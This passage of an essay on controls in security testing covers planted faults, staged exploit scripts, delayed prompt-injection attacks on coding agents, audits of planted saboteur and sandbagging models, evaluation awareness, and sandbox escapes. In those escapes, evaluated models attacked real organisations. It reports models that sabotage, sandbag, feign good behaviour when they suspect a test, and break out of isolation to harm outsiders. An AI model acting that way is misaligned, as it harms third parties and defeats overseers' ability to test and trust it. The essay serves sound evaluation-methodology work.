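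That result may not carry over to security. Hill also cites Loise and colleagues, who found that the standard kinds of mutants are unlikely to create comparable security flaws, and designed 15 new kinds to do so. A security flaw is often a missing check, as in Hill's fourth forgery, and breaking existing code doesn't always imitate a missing check. Attackers also look for faults the tests missed, so the most important faults may be those least like the planted ones.

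A small variation in a planted fault can determine whether a program detects it. Ami and colleagues tested nine programs that search for misused encryption. One of them, CryptoGuard, reported the outdated cipher "DES" but did not report it when the name was written "des". According to Hill, the study recorded 76 cases of a program having a flaw, and 45 of them were found only through such variations. Planting only the textbook version of each misuse would have led testers to overestimate what the programs could detect.

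Delcourt and colleagues planted faults in software design diagrams and asked language models to find them, using six combinations of model and prompt. They then compared the share of faults each combination caught with a manual study of how accurate its reports were. In 11 of 15 pairs, the same combination did better on both measures. This gives some support for using planted faults to rank detectors, but with only six combinations, the agreement could be due to chance. Even a correct ranking wouldn't show that any detector's sensitivity to real faults is as high as its score on planted faults.

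Real faults can also occur in places where nobody plants any. Bilal and Mughal studied a rental-search assistant that kept shipping with bugs even though it passed all 1,553 of its tests. Of 252 bug fixes, 110 were for faults that no test of a single component could have observed, such as those that appeared only in a running browser. Planting faults inside the components would not have estimated how well the tests detected these faults.

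A tester can make planted faults more like real ones by copying faults that have occurred before. SandboxEscapeBench does this with documented weaknesses. A company could do the same with its own past firewall mistakes and hide some of them from the people who write the tests. These faults are realistic, but somebody managed to find them, so they probably lead testers to overestimate the test's sensitivity to faults that nobody has found yet.

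## Negative controls and refusals for the right reason

A detector that raises the alarm on its own will pass any positive control. Hill's false score of 119 out of 119 came about this way. A constant false alarm is fairly easy to notice because it also appears with the safeguards on. A false alarm only in the unsafe configuration is worse because it produces the results the tester hopes for.

Suppose the tester of the document converter has a setup program check that the forbidden listener is up. The program connects to it from outside the sandbox before each run with the firewall rule off. The detector counts any connection as an escape, and the attack script crashes on its first line every time. The log will show connections in all 20 runs with the rule off and in none of the 20 runs with it on. Nothing in the sandbox ever tried to connect, so these results don't show that the rule works,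 even though they look like good evidence for it.

A negative control would reveal the mistake only if the tester runs it in the unsafe configuration. With the rule off and the attack removed, the log should be empty, but in this case it would show a connection every time. The random code word from the earlier firewall test would also prevent this mistake.

A detector may also raise false alarms only some of the time. Suppose that, with the rule off, it reports an escape in 12 of 20 runs with the attack and in 8 of 20 without it. Let *a* be the attack's true success rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. If false alarms occur independently of real escapes, the share of attack runs with an alarm is *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*. If that share is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, then *a* is about 33%, not 60%. With so few runs, the difference between 12 and 8 could easily be due to chance.

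### Scripts that stage their own evidence

A proof of concept is a short program meant to demonstrate a security flaw. Larson, who works on the security teams of several open-source projects, writes in *The vulnerability might be in the proof-of-concept* that he frequently sees ones that contain the vulnerability themselves. Because the script also uses a project's code, the person reporting the flaw blames the project. For example, a script might run untrusted text as a command and then print the result with the project's library. The command would run no matter which library the script used to print the result.

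A script can also create the conditions for a failure by skipping safeguards. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes a report that claimed attackers could make a program unavailable because an internal function doesn't catch a certain error. The proof of concept called that function directly, bypassing the safeguards that usually surround it. The report didn't show how an outsider could cause the error.

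Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, looked for such problems in scripts for 102 known vulnerabilities, from a project that uses language models to reproduce them. One script was supposed to exploit an OpenSSL flaw triggered by a malformed network message. Instead, it called an OpenSSL function with an empty argument, which crashed the program even with the official fix installed. A comment in the script read "simulate vulnerability". Another script always printed that it had triggered its vulnerability, without checking.

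As controls, Chen ran the script against a patched version of the software and gave the vulnerable version harmless input. Neither control should produce the sign of a successful attack, such as a crash. But 20 of the 30 signs that Chen could check against a patched version still appeared, as did 7 of the 16 that Chen could check with harmless input. The two controls catch different faults, since two signs disappeared on the patched version but still appeared with harmless input.

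The scripts' own success messages were almost useless as evidence. They appeared in 6 of the 10 cases where the patch removed the sign and in 11 of the 20 where it didn't, so a success message multiplies the odds that the sign depends on the vulnerability by only 0.60/0.55, or about 1.1.

The count of 20 probably overstates the false alarms, because some of the "patched" versions never received the fix. They ran on old operating systems that no longer had a source for it, so a real attack would still work on them. Chen also examined only one collection and calls the results exploratory.

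### Keeping the attacker away from the evidence

A detector can make staging harder by planting a secret and checking how it comes back. *Antiproof* (2026) checks whether programs demonstrate the flaws they claim to, and one of its tests requires the target to send a secret to a listener. The detector rejects the secret if it comes directly from the attacking program. In another test, the attacker must make the target write a file, and the detector first makes sure that the file doesn't already exist. *Ulysses* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of blocking the attacking AI agent from connecting to the listeners.

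The detector can also cause the event it is looking for, for instance by sending requests to the application to see what has changed. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) therefore confirms that its detector sends none. It also requires the detector to stay silent before the attack, raise the alarm when a reference attack hits the vulnerable version, and stay silent when the patched version blocks the same attack.

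To check for false alarms, *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) took 100 results that the detector had scored as vulnerable, repeated each attack on a fresh installation and confirmed all 100 by hand. By the 3/*n* rule, at most about 3% of such alarms are false, at 95% confidence. This is the share of alarms that are false, whereas the *f* in the odds formula is the chance that a safe system sets off an alarm. Estimating *f* would require attacking systems known to be safe.

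### Removing one element of an attack at a time

Matched arms can also show whether an attack succeeded for the reason the tester assumed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSafe*, studied delayed attacks, in which an attacker plants an instruction in something an AI agent keeps, such as its memory or a shared file. When a user later makes a harmless request, the agent reads the stored material and does what the attacker wanted.

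The researchers ran these attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. They then repeated each attack in four other arms, each with a different element removed. The table covers the 279 cases with a valid result in all five arms.

| Arm | Change | Successful attacks | Explanation the arm tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | None | 72 | |
| Clean source | A harmless version replaces the malicious material | 1 | The ordinary task or the detector produces the alarm |
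| No persistence | The material can't survive until the later request | 7 | Reading the material once is enough |
| No trigger | An unrelated task replaces the later request | 0 | The stored material causes harm whatever the user asks |
| Cleanup | The material survives but disappears just before the later request | 5 | The harm no longer depends on the stored copy |

The clean-source arm is a negative control. Its one success was a false alarm caused by a marker on the local machine rather than by a malicious instruction. One false alarm in 279 cases gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.7% on the false alarm rate, so false alarms of this kind can't explain the full attack's 25.8% success rate.

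Removing any one of the four elements cut the number of successes by at least 90%, so nearly all of the successful attacks needed all four. The reductions can't be read as shares of the credit, because they add up to far more than 100%.

The 7 successes without persistence and the 5 after cleanup are harder to explain. The instruction may have survived somewhere else, or the detector may have made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues ran each case once per arm and published only the totals for these arms, so outsiders can't check whether the full attack succeeded in the same cases. The cases are also variations on 79 basic designs, so the 279 results are weaker evidence than 279 independent ones.

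None of these comparisons means much unless the intended change took place. If the cleanup step deletes the wrong file, the attack succeeds and the tester wrongly concludes that the attack doesn't need the stored material. If the step deletes so much that the agent can't start, the attack fails and the tester wrongly concludes that removing the material stopped it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore count a result only after verifying that the right material was replaced, blocked or removed at the right time and that everything unrelated is still in place. If they can't verify this, they treat the run as invalid, whatever its result. Chen's comparisons with "patched" versions that never received the patch would also be invalid under this rule.

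### Vulnerable code with the fix in its comments

A detector can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) asks AI agents to write missing parts of real programs that once had a vulnerability. The instructions never mention security, and hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it is secure.

Many of the cases came from an earlier collection with its own security tests. Wu and colleagues found that many of those tests searched the source code for a keyword or an error message instead of attacking the running program. Adding a single comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, made one set of tests pass.

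Running such a test on the ordinary vulnerable code wouldn't reveal the problem. That code lacks both the fix and the words the test searches for, so the test correctly fails it. Wu and colleagues therefore pasted every line of the fix into the vulnerable code as a comment. The program behaved exactly as before, but its text now contained the whole fix. If the security tests passed this version, they were matching text, and the researchers dropped the task.

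This is a positive control, because the program is still vulnerable and the tests must show it. The real fix also had to pass the security tests and the functional tests. Without that requirement, tests that fail every program would have been acceptable.

The same trick works on a firewall. Suppose a detector searches the settings file for the blocking rule to decide whether traffic can get out. The tester can comment out the rule and reload the settings. The rule then no longer blocks anything, but the detector still finds it.

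A control that puts the fix in a comment catches only the crudest kind of text matching. A test that ignores comments but still reads the code instead of running it would pass this control. A harder version would put the fix in a function that the program never calls.

### Why the system refused

A system under test can also refuse an attack for a reason unrelated to the safeguard. This is a routine problem in evaluations under Common Criteria, an international standard that governments use when they buy security products. An accredited laboratory tests a product, such as a router, against a list of claims. Patel (2026) draws partly on experience as an evaluator in *SoK*, a study of how these evaluations go wrong. Most of an evaluator's work is giving the device invalid inputs, such as wrong passwords or broken security certificates, and checking whether it refuses them.

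Patel gives three conditions for a convincing refusal. The evaluator must be able to cause the failure, the device must refuse for the right reason, and the evaluator must be able to show that it did.

Causing the failure can be difficult. A manufacturer may claim that a device shuts down if its source of random numbers degrades, but often the evaluator cannot degrade that source from outside the device. The manufacturer then supplies a modified version in which the evaluator can trigger the fault. The test shows how that version behaves, not how the one customers buy does. Patel recommends that the product itself include a supported way to trigger such failures.

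The reason for a refusal matters because a device can reject almost any input by accident. If it rejects a broken certificate with an unrelated error, it hasn't passed the test. For example, a device that checks only the expiry date will refuse an expired certificate with a forged signature, and so seem to detect forgeries. The evaluator should use a certificate whose only defect is the forged signature, and confirm that the device accepts the same certificate with a valid signature.

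Showing the reason for a refusal is hardest on an encrypted connection. If an evaluator enters a wrong password over SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login, the recorded traffic shows encrypted data and then a closed connection. The terminal doesn't display the password either. The record proves that the device ended the connection, but the evaluator's notes are the only evidence of why. Patel suggests that devices record the reason for each refusal in a log or an error code.

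A log entry is useful, but the device under test writes it and may get it wrong. A matched run gives separate evidence. If the right password works for the same account from the same machine a moment later, and the wrong one then fails again, the password is the natural explanation for the refusals.

Patel worked at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and makes no claim about how often these problems occur, but the three conditions apply however common the problems are. The sandbox test has to meet them too, and a count of the packets the firewall rule dropped serves the same purpose as the log entry Patel recommends.

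### Blocking attacks and staying useful

Even if a system refuses attacks for the right reason, it performs poorly if it also refuses legitimate requests. A benign-use check tests for this. For example, the reverse control in *Doc2Harness* opens a permitted link. This kind of check also guards against counting an attack as blocked when it failed only because the agent made no tool call.

Wu and colleagues ran all 762 candidate tasks with an agent that wrote no code, which should have failed both sets of tests every time. In eight tasks it got an unexpected score, mostly because the service couldn't start without the missing code and so passed the security tests. The researchers removed these tasks.

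As in Agent Security Bench, a system can also look safer than it is if testers count runs that measured nothing as failed attacks. In the main *HarnessSafe* comparison, the agent program Kimi Code produced valid results in only 202 of 328 cases, partly because it lacked features that some attacks needed. Its attack success rate was 8.9% (18 of 202). Counting the other 126 cases as safe would have lowered the rate to 5.5%.

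Better security doesn't always make a system less useful. Wu and colleagues repeated their benchmark with four models after adding one sentence that asked for secure code. The table gives the share of the 450 tasks in which the code worked and the share in which it also passed the security tests.

| Model | Works: before | Works: after | Works and secure: before | Works and secure: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
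| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, the reminder produced much more secure code with little change in how often the code worked, so the gain can't have come from code that was secure only because it did nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's security rate rose by about one percentage point, and the rate at which its code worked fell by about three. Each model tried each task once per condition, so changes that small may be due to chance.

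The combined score prevents a useless program from passing as secure, but it doesn't show how the other programs failed. Suppose two agents both write working, secure code for 25% of tasks. If one writes working code for 90% of tasks and the other for 30%, the first delivers working but vulnerable code for 65% of tasks, compared with 5% for the second. A user would soon notice the second agent's failures, but could deploy the first agent's code without realising anything was wrong.

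## Positive controls in tests of AI models' abilities and conduct

A company that wants to know whether a language model would sabotage its code has no equivalent of the firewall rule that a sandbox tester can switch off to see the connection go through.

The unsafe configuration then has to take another form. Researchers can train a copy of the model to misbehave and check whether the test detects it. If they are measuring a dangerous ability, they can remove the model's usual filters and refusals, so that a failure reflects inability rather than refusal. They can also leave the model unchanged and put it where misconduct is possible, for example on a machine with an open internet connection.

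### Planted saboteurs

An alignment audit searches a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. In the hidden-objective audit that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to be subtly misaligned and asked human investigators to find out what was wrong with it. Anthropic writes in its April 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, that investigators could identify the behaviour and trace its cause. It also writes that this is the only one of its major exercises in which it worked extensively to make the planted trait hard to discover. The success shows that an audit can find a well-hidden aim, so an audit that finds nothing is some evidence against a similar aim. But the exercise tested one kind of aim in one small model, and the investigators knew it was an exercise.

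In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three copies of an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. Two benign versions served as negative controls. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher who didn't know which model was which then had two hours to judge all five. He judged them all correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

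The automated auditor alone would have found only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but its overall report averaged thousands of them, so the two subtler saboteurs did not stand out from other kinds of misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A company that runs only the automated part therefore can't claim the three-out-of-three result.

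Even for the full procedure, three detections out of three are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. With a sensitivity of 37%, a null result multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only 1.6. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did, so the result is little evidence that the procedure would catch a model that tries to avoid detection.

Both benign models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, apparently because of the extra training. Treutlein and colleagues note that scores alone would have exposed every saboteur if the benign models had behaved as well as the released one. Comparing the saboteurs with the released model would have been misleading, because the benign models would have stood out too. The right comparison for a model trained to misbehave is a model given similar training without the misbehaviour.

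In a more recent exercise, which Anthropic describes in the same risk report, the planted model put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit never triggered this behaviour, but Anthropic's separate monitoring caught the bugs. Anthropic considers the audit's failure consistent with its view that audits may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs during them. That is a fair reading, and the failure also means that the audit's null results are not evidence against behaviour that builds up over several sessions.

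Anthropic says auditing succeeded in all its previous exercises, which slightly overstates the results. In one exercise, the automated auditor, working without human help, found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had given a model through written instructions. One of the three it missed was quiet underperformance on research, which is relevant to the risks the report assesses.

### When the audit accuses innocent models

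A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does badly on a test. If a model sandbags on a test for dangerous abilities, its developer could release it believing that it lacks them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, their scores on at least one test had to rise by at least 10 percentage points, to show that they had the ability and weren't using it without the password. The other three did not underperform, but the team could give them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. Earlier blind audits, including the hidden-objective audit, had not let the model builders design innocent models that looked guilty.

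With 160 person-hours, the auditing team flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three models that weren't sandbagging. Anyone who relied on the audit to choose a model for release would have chosen the other sandbagging model, because it was the only one not flagged.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models to full performance, which helped the auditors find the one they had missed. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, and the auditors still misjudged three of the five. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this training to remove any sandbagging before measuring a model's abilities, whether or not anyone suspects it. A low score after such training is better evidence that the ability is missing. The method may work less well on a model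 that underperforms to serve its own goals, because a password lock may be easier to undo.

### How the planting affects the result

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours on a larger scale. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or holding secret geopolitical loyalties. They made four versions for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. They confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, so if a test misses a behaviour, it can't be because the planting failed.

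An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

That average combines two very different success rates. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents that described it. The overall figure implies a rate of about 31% when they had trained it on examples of the behaviour itself. If these rates carried over to real audits, a null result would multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 6.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Nobody knows which rate better matches faults that arise by accident, so a developer who reports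 only the higher one will overstate what the audit can detect.

Sensitivity also depends on the behaviour, and an extra tool can make an audit better at finding one problem but worse at finding another. In ordinary chat, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. When it also had reports from Petri, the kind of automated auditor that Treutlein and colleagues used, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41.

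Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator knows this. The benchmark therefore measures how well an investigator can name a behaviour, which is easier than deciding whether a model has one at all.

### AISI's runs with open internet access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept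 it, but the maintainer refused.

The models could attack outsiders only because they had an internet connection. A test on a closed network would have recorded no such attacks, however willing the models were to make them.

The runs are still not a matched control, because AISI describes no second arm that differed in only one respect. Several things might have contributed to the rule-breaking. The connection was open and the classifiers were off. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because models also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also didn't know beforehand what would happen, whereas with a true control it would have.

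A better comparison would use a simulated internet, where models could attempt the same actions harmlessly. One pair of arms could differ only in the classifiers, and another only in the faulty prompt. Adding an arm with the connection closed wouldn't help, since it couldn't show how the models treat outsiders.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 committed 17 of the 19 acts of misconduct, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol committed the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models committed none in 44 runs. These numbers don't give reliable rates, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

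AISI discovered the incident three days after the first of these actions, when its general security monitoring detected traffic through the anonymity network Tor. It had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. Internet access had been standard in its cyber tests, so the absence of reported incidents in earlier ones is weak evidence that models behaved well. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar conduct. In September 2026, Anthropic also revised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low rather than very low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

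### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

Some tests measure what a model enables people to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

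The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant. This is a null result, because the worrying outcome would have been a clear advantage for the AI group.

Neither group had help already known to raise completion. In drug-trial terms, Hong and colleagues compared a new drug with a placebo but not with an established drug. A third group could have worked with an experienced tutor, for example. If the tutored group's completion rate had also been about 6%, eight weeks was probably too short for any help to make a difference, and the AI result would mean very little. If half of the tutored group had finished, the AI result would be much more reassuring.

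The low completion rate made the trial less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, a 2.9-fold increase in the odds. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% finished without AI. At that rate, the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a threefold increase in the odds and a 36% chance of detecting a twofold increase, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

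Each of these chances is the value of *s* for an effect of a particular size. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the null result multiplies the odds of "no effect" against "a threefold increase" by about 3.5, but it multiplies the odds of "no effect" against "a twofold increase" by only about 1.5.

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the study. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a 26% reduction to more than a doubling, and includes no effect. Their model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. The analysis is evidence against a very large effect, though they chose it after seeing how few people had finished. Their conclusion that AI "did not substantially increase" completion is reasonable if "substantially" means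 threefold, but the trial can't exclude a doubling.

Some other results suggest that AI did help. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the difference was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Counting steps is more sensitive than counting completed sequences, because people can make progress without finishing. These results show that the trial could detect a difference on easier parts of the work, but they don't replace a positive control, since nobody knew beforehand that AI would help with those parts.

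In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. This doesn't show that the laboratory trial could have detected a benefit, because answering questions and writing code require different skills from keeping cells alive. The laboratory trial also covers only models from mid-2025 and people with four hours of training in using them.

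### Models that recognise a test

A firewall handles a test packet like any other packet, but a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. It can hide misconduct if the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. It can also cause misconduct in a test, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do if it expected real consequences.

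One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs shows how this can defeat an audit. In a test conversation, someone without the authority to do so pressed the model to release another AI system. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned its hidden goal of sabotage, considered that the request might be a test, and noted that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have scored it as good behaviour. The written reasoning revealed the model's goal, but a model that left such thoughts out would have passed the test.

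In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They showed the models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models.

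Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also partly reflect writing style. Models tended to rate real conversations as more genuine if Claude had written the replies than if GPT or Gemini had, and which model wrote them accounted for about 11% of the variation in these ratings. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real conversations from the same family of models as the one under test.

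Other researchers examine the model's internal activity instead of asking it. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 70% on the same scale. An April 2026 Transformer news article, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, even in its reasoning.

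Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. In one study, changing models' internal awareness of being tested had effects on safety-related behaviour that varied in size and direction from model to model. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

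A model with a planted behaviour may react to tests differently from a real saboteur, so the measured sensitivity may be too high, as with planted firewall faults. If an audit catches 90% of planted saboteurs, but half of all real ones would recognise every test and behave well throughout, it catches only 45% of real saboteurs, assuming it catches 90% of the other half. More tests of the same kind won't help, because the models that recognise the existing tests would recognise those too.

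Developers can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic inhibited the internal activity associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and repeated its tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions. There was little effect on deception or power-seeking, which is another null result that needs its own positive control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues have built one. They trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity and found that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has shown that this method also works in its own tests. It relies more on monitored use inside the company, where there is no test to recognise, although such use includes fewer extreme situations.

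Another approach is to change what the model can see. Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This comparison, which is close to a matched one, suggests that a mistaken belief about being in a simulation was not the only reason for the attack. But it covers a single incident, and the model might still have doubted that the situation was real.

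Testers who can't resolve such doubts can decline to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

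## What a passed positive control does not show

A passed positive control shows that the test can reveal this kind of failure by this route, but does not rule out other routes. If the script reaches the tester's listener with the firewall rule off and fails with the rule on, the company knows that the rule stops the kind of connection the script makes. The document converter might still be able to save a file to a shared folder that another machine copies to the internet, and the listener's log would stay empty.

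Running the same script more often doesn't help, because every run tries the same route. The tester has to test more routes, but can't count the ones nobody has thought of.

### Herley's argument

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues in four steps that no observation can establish that a system is secure.

1. To call a system secure is to say that certain bad outcomes will not happen, with no end date.
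2. A bad outcome refutes the claim, but a period without one doesn't confirm it, because the bad outcome may simply not have happened yet.
3. People can therefore observe that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure.
4. It follows that nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. They would need to find a system that is secure without the measure, and they can't observe that any system is secure.

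Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe, since someone may guess his tomorrow. He concludes that security advice can only accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify dropping one.

The argument depends on leaving the time period open. Herley accepts that a prediction with a stated interval is testable, and so is the claim that a measure is enough to stop a particular attack, because one successful attack would refute it. "With the rule on, this script will not reach this listener in any of today's 20 runs" is a claim of this sort. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, add that vague claims are the easiest to support and the hardest to refute. Their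 example is "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge", which no counterexample can refute because the speaker never says who counts as a true Scotsman. "Our sandbox withstands any realistic attack" has the same defect because it doesn't say which attacks count as realistic.

Positive controls can also help show that a safeguard isn't needed against a named attack. If the script can't get out even with the firewall rule off, and the tester has confirmed that the script and listener work, then the rule isn't needed to stop that script. The rule may still be needed to stop another attack, so Herley's point about security in general still holds.

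Passing many bounded tests doesn't show that a system is secure, either. In Herley's example, a system meets every goal on a list, and testers can check each one, but an attacker can use a method that isn't on the list. Mathematical proofs have a similar limit because they start from assumptions about what attackers can't do, and only experience can show that such an assumption is wrong.

None of this conflicts with the odds formula. Herley's argument is about establishing security, and a null result can make safety much more probable without establishing it.

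### An open connection and an unknown flaw

Two disclosures in July 2026 show which failures a simple connection test can catch. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a secret text, in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts described the environments as simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In one, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

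Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew that the connection was open, and the sentence in the prompt did not close it.

A connection probe, like the script in the firewall test, could have exposed the error before any model started work. A connection from the exercise to a listener on the internet would have disproved the claim of isolation. The tester would need a positive control only if the probe got no connection. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

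A probe that ran only where the model started could have missed a path to the internet from another machine. In one incident, the model's own container had direct internet access, but Anthropic says the machines the models reached during the exercises were connected too.

Testing the connection directly is also much more sensitive than waiting for a model to misuse it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, someone who watched 1,000 simulations would have at least a 90% chance of seeing no incident, even if the connection was open the whole time.

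In the case that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, agents left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A simple block test would still have indicated isolation. The test script could have connected with the block off and failed with it on, and both results would have been correct, because the environment had no direct internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that this restriction "proved insufficient".

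The two failures need different checks.

| Check | Open connection nobody knew about | Unknown flaw in a permitted service |
|---|---|---|
| Read the network settings | Only if the settings match what the system really does | No |
| Run a connection probe that has passed a positive control | Yes, if it runs from every machine the model can reach | No |
| Tell a capable agent to look for a way out | Very likely | Possibly, depending on its skill and budget |
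| Monitor traffic during the run | Yes, but only after a connection | Possibly, if the monitor covers the permitted service |

LatticeFlow AI offers a check of the kind in the top row. It gives an environment a score of 1 if its settings restrict outgoing traffic and 0 if they don't. The check is quick and worth doing, but according to its documentation, it doesn't verify that the restrictions are enforced while the system runs.

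Anthropic has since adopted a version of the third check. Its new rules for evaluators, according to the software vendor Waxell, include having the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A failure to escape is still only weak evidence that the sandbox has no flaws harder to exploit than those the model is known to be able to exploit.

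A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, also warns against treating the two failures as one. Both can happen to the same company. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had exploited a real website during one of Irregular's exercises, and stressed that this involved a misconfiguration rather than a sophisticated escape.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes experiments that would test adaptive escape and misconfiguration separately. In the adaptive escape test, the network would be sealed, but the researchers would plant weaknesses that an agent could combine to get out. In the misconfiguration test, the instructions would say that the task is offline, but the agent would be able to reach a decoy network. The agent should notice the contradiction, stop and tell someone. Raftari also plans negative controls, including tasks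 that need no outside resources and tasks with an open network that the instructions describe correctly.

Raftari has not run these experiments and says the framework has no empirical validation yet. The design is sensible, but its escape arm would use planted faults, which may not resemble real ones.

### Anthropic's missed incident

A search through old records can pass a positive control and still miss incidents in records it leaves out. Anthropic's first review found three incidents, so its method could detect one. But Anthropic later discovered that the review had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

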